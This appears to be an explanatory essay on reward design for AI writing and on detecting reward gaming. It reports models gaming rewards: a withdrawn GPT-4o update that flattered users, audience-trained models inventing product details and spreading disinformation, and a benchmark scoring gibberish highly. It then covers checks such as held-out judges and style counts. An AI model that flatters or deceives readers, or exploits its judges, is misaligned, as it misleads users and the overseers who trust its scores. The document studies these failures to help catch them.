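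### Rewards for resembling expert writing

All these rewards depend on a judge's taste, and model judges often prefer AI writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed a section from high-quality scientific papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements. As judges, the same two models preferred the replacement over the original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When they scored the sections against rubrics written by a model, the replacement won every time.

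Li and colleagues therefore assume that the expert's version is better and search for rubrics that score it higher. A language model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics, keeping the revision whose rubrics most favour the experts. The first rubrics rewarded sections for covering as much of the paper as possible, while later ones rewarded leaving out what belonged elsewhere. On papers that the search hadn't used, the experts' average score went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.8 points above it. The researchers then train a writing model on the new rubrics, look for other rubrics on which the experts still outscore it, and repeat.

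They also applied the method to fiction, using books by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel winners. On a scale where the author's own continuation of a story scores 10, training raised a mid-sized model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, above Claude Opus 5's 6.8. But Claude had not trained on those rubrics, so this doesn't show that the smaller model writes better. In a blind test, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 19 times out of 20, but the test was small and they had designed the method themselves. For Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, which they attribute partly to a weak judge during training.

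### Predicting the real next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, proposed a reward that doesn't need a judge. Under it, a plan for the next chapter of a published novel is good if it makes the real next chapter easier to predict. They measure this with perplexity (PPL):

PPL = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that a language model gave to each token of the chapter just before seeing it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Training then works as follows:

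1. The researchers stop a novel at the end of a chapter. They give a planning model that chapter, summaries of the plot so far and of the whole story, notes on the main characters, and a short synopsis of what happens next.
2. The planning model reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. A second model, which never changes, goes through the real next chapter token by token, once without the plan and once with it. A program calculates the perplexity each time.
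4. The program works out the improvement as a percentage: 100 × (1 − PPL with the plan / PPL without it).
5. The plan earns nothing for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one below 1%, 0.9 for one below 2%, and 1 for anything higher.
6. Training makes the planning model more likely to produce plans that earned more. Afterwards, the unchanged second model writes new chapters from its plans.

If a plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the plan earns a reward of 0.9. Flattery and a confident tone don't help, because the published chapter is fixed. But the reward measures predictability, and *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses the same task, calls the reward a proxy. A plan may earn credit by making names and routine phrases easier to predict without improving the story.

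People who worked in creative writing preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan an estimated 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison involved only 20 pairs of chapters, so the second result could easily be chance. Over 60 pairs, the improvement in perplexity correlated at 0.33 with people's preferences, so it tracks quality a little.

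This reward may limit a model to human level, because it is highest for plans that make the author's actual chapter easiest to predict. Suppose the author ends a quarrel with a convenient storm. A plan with a better ending, one that grows out of the characters, makes the author's chapter harder to predict, so it probably gets no reward.

The limit isn't exact, since a model that learns from many authors could pick up what they have in common without their individual lapses, and so write more consistently than any of them. But it wouldn't be rewarded for an improvement that none of them made. Li and colleagues' method, which they hope can lead to superhuman writing, has a similar problem. If a model wrote better than the experts, the search would look for rubrics that penalise whatever made it better.

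Gurung and Lapata's small models were far from this limit. In early trials, people almost always preferred the real chapters, so the researchers left those chapters out of the later comparisons.

### Training on readers' reactions

Rewards based on what readers do aren't limited to the level of human writing, because a text can get more clicks or votes than anything a person has written. Meta's ad model, for instance, improved on its predecessor after training on click records. But flattering or deceiving readers may be an easier way for a model to get a better reaction than writing better.

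In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company thought this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

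OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reactions. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since it measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

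El and Zou (2025) tested the same danger in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and instructed them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. They then trained the model to make the winning message more likely.

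After one kind of training, the first model's social media posts beat posts from its untrained version in 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the sales task, one pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail counted against the model only if they doubted it. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness.

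El and Zou report more harmful content in nine of ten cases, but many of the increases were tiny. Their headline 14% rise in deceptive marketing is a change from 2.28% to 2.60% of 1,024 pitches, or about three more pitches, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation from about 17 posts to 49 is much too large to be chance. In the second model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while the posts won slightly more contests. Training for an audience can therefore make a model more deceptive, but doesn't always do so. Some of the appeal carried over to real people, who chose the trained second model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

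### Signs of gaming and checks for it

A training score that keeps rising while another measure of quality stalls or falls is a strong sign of gaming. To see this, a developer needs to track a second outcome that is never used in training. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the version trained only on the quality score got the highest quality scores during training. But the share of test prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 83.4% to 80.4%, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens. By counting false claims, El and Zou found a harm that was not visible in the audience's votes. These results are good evidence for the check, but it works only if gaming would damage the second outcome.

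Growing length and self-praise are easy to measure too. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the ordinary reward model added explanations of how well it had met the request. These took up 22% of its average answer, compared with less than 5% for the model trained on comparisons.

Simple counts can also detect changes that don't affect a model judge's scores. Sentences in Li and colleagues' human stories averaged 17 words, while the untrained model's averaged 13. After training on the rubrics, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, and it used about 60% more semicolons than the human writers. When the researchers added a reward for matching the human writers' sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words and semicolon use fell to the human rate. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the difference apparently didn't affect the judge's scoring.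 A sudden change in sentence length is a reason to look more closely, even though long sentences aren't a fault in themselves. However, such counts are less useful as an independent warning once they become part of the reward.

Held-out raters are people or model judges whose verdicts weren't used in training. Li and colleagues provide good evidence for using held-out model judges, based on three sets of rubrics for scientific papers. After training on the first set, their model's score on it rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human score of 10. On the second set, which wasn't used in training, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Judged only by the first set, the model would have seemed to write better than the experts.

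A held-out judge can still share the weakness that the model has learned to exploit. WritingBench played no part in Jia and colleagues' training, yet it gave the model that wrote gibberish the highest score of any model they tested. Human readers would have noticed the gibberish at once, but people can miss subtler gaming, as ChatGPT's trial users did. Raters who differ from those whose judgments shaped the reward are therefore a safer choice. If a developer trained a model on votes from the public, for example, a panel of editors would be a more independent check than more members of the public.

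Loss of variety is harder to notice, since it doesn't show in any single story. Motwani and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. By the end of training, it had fallen to 73% of its starting value with the fixed rubric, but only to 93% with the growing one. The model trained on the fixed rubric also repeated phrases more, and a few of its stories contained stray words in other languages. It still beat the untrained model more often than not, and the study doesn't show that falling entropy predicts worse stories. A tester who can't see the probabilities could have the model answer one request fifty times, count the repeated names, openings and endings, and compare the counts with those from fifty human writers.

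Delayed surveys would ask readers days or weeks later whether they still think well of a text or regret acting on it. A good argument for them is that a thumbs-up records only an immediate reaction, and most of the persuasive effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded within months. But none of these training experiments surveyed readers later, so they provide no evidence that such a survey would catch gaming.

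Any of these checks can become a target for optimization. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best with a held-out panel, a new panel has to judge that version, as in the two-panel contest for stories.
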